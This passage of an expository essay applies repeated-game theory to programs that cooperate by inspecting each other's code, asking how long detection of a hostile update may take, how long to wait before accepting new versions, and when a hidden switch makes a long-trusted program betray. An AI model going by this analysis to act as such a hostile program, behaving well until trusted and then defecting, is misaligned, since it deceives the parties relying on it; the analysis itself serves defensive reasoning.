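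If Ann's program met such a model once a minute, an hourly check that caught the change the first time would limit *d* to about 60. But the check shows only that something changed, perhaps just the provider's hardware. Chauvin and colleagues found about 2.2 likely changes a year per model endpoint at one provider and 0.8 at another. If Ann ended cooperation after each of them, she would be back to exact matching. Otherwise, *d* keeps growing until she has also determined that the new version is hostile. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats even detecting a change as a balance between false alarms, missed changes and the cost of queries.

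### What is waiting worth?

Ann can also reject a new version for a while, in case someone else exposes it as hostile. Suppose Bob has already switched, so both programs defect while she waits. Compared with accepting the update, she loses 2 points per encounter if it is faithful and saves 1 if it is hostile and still unexposed. Waiting through one more encounter is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the update is faithful is below 1/3, the same break-even point as before.

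That chance rises as time passes without bad news. If *u* is the share of hostile updates that would still be unexposed by now, Ann should accept once *u* is below 2*q*/(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.2, she should wait until half of all hostile updates would have been exposed. In Santos-Grueiro's sample of package attacks, half were exposed within about three hours. If *q* starts above 1/3, she should accept immediately.

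Software developers wait a week before installing updates that are nearly always harmless, partly because the old version of a package usually keeps working in the meantime, so they lose little. Ann would be in the same position if Bob kept his old version running while she waited. Developers also wait because a malicious package can do far more damage than a good update does good.

Suppose that Ann loses *L* points once if she accepts a hostile version, that the programs meet once a day, and that 999 updates in 1,000 are faithful. If she waits one day before accepting an update, she loses about 2 points of cooperation. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, one day was enough to stop 36 of 41 malicious releases, and at that rate the wait is worthwhile if *L* is above roughly 2,300. If she waited another six days, she would lose 12 more points and stop only 4 more releases, so the longer wait is worthwhile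 only if *L* is above roughly 123,000.

Few projects seem to match the delay to the stakes in this way. Projects can set a separate delay for each type of update, but Tanaka and colleagues found each of these settings in fewer than 10% of the configurations they examined. Of the 75 decisions to adopt a delay purely for security reasons, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* raises an objection that also applies to Ann's wait. If a hostile version of Bob's program can be detected only when it defects in a real encounter, and all his counterparts wait a week before dealing with it, they learn nothing about it during that week.

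### Larger and hidden temptations

Unequal stakes change both thresholds. If a hostile update leaves Ann *L* points worse off in each encounter than mutual defection would, accepting a range beats exact matching only when *q* is above *L*/(*L* + 2). If *L* is 100, *q* must be above 98%.

The size of Bob's temptation matters just as much. If each hostile encounter earns him *t* points more than cooperation would, he stays faithful only if δ^*d* is at least *t*/(*t* + 2). At δ = 0.99 and the standard *t* = 1, Ann can take 109 encounters to notice. At *t* = 10 she has 18, and at *t* = 100 she has to notice after the first. When a program controls large sums, detecting a hostile update afterward gives little protection, so safety depends almost entirely on the test before acceptance.

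Ann may not know how large *t* is. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) analyses a patient seller who always gains by betraying short-sighted buyers, when only the seller knows by how much. The most the seller can earn in equilibrium depends on this private information only through the smallest gain that the buyers consider possible. In the seller's best equilibria, the seller's behaviour also changes over time, so Ann can't simply treat the share of faithful updates in Bob's record as the *q* for his next update.

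### Several counterparts

More observers can shorten the time to discovery. In Kinateder's three-player version of the game, all players move simultaneously, and a cooperator gets 0 if anyone else defects. If one player notices a defection immediately and the other notices one period later, the threshold for δ rises from 1/3 to 0.414. The threshold never exceeds 1/2, however long the slower player's delay, because the quick observer responds by defecting, which cuts the first defector's payoff from 4 to 2 even while the slower player keeps cooperating.

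This doesn't carry over to programs that meet in pairs. If Carol notices that Bob's update is hostile, her defection doesn't reduce his payoff from encounters with Ann. If Bob meets all his counterparts equally often, the average of δ^*d* over them has to reach 1/3 to deter him. Suppose he has three counterparts. One notices after a single encounter, and the other two never do. Even at δ = 0.99, the average is 0.33, which is just too low.

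Carol could warn the others, but she may gain nothing by it. Block and Levine study this problem in a game where players give one another gifts and witnesses can report how someone behaved, at a small loss to their own payoff. A purely self-interested witness would stay silent. Reporting becomes worthwhile if it is part of the shared code of conduct, because others may detect a player whose code leaves it out and withhold gifts from that player. Detection has to be accurate enough that the expected loss of gifts exceeds the payoff given up by reporting. Ann's program could likewise cooperate only with programs whose code passes on warnings. *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* reports a similar result in its abstract for evolving populations, where outcomes are more efficient the more accurately players recognise one another's behaviour.

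### When faithfulness itself can change

The condition on *d* assumes that Ann never forgives. That policy is hard to keep up when Bob's program has successors, since the next version may be faithful again.

Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, studied a related problem in which a government is either trustworthy or opportunistic and households can't see which. If the type never changes, a patient opportunistic government imitates a trustworthy one forever, because a single betrayal would permanently reveal its type. But if each government has even a tiny chance of being replaced unseen by one of the other type, the opportunistic government no longer does this. After a betrayal, it behaves well at some times and badly at others while trust slowly returns. Once households trust it enough, it betrays them with certainty.

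A hidden update that turns a faithful program into a hostile one, or back, is much like such a replacement. By Phelan's result, a long run of good behaviour could then end in betrayal. But the result has two limits here. Phelan's households can't read anything like source code, whereas a sound test of each new version would reveal the change. In the equilibrium he describes, they also respond only to their current belief about the government, so they never withhold trust just to punish it.

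If Ann does punish Bob but returns to cooperation after *n* encounters, he stays faithful only if

δ^*d*(3 − 2δ^*n*) ≥ 1

At δ = 0.9, she needs one round of punishment if she notices a hostile update after one encounter, five rounds if she notices after five, and 26 if she notices after ten. Slow detection therefore also delays forgiveness, since a faithful successor released during those 26 rounds would have to wait until they ended.
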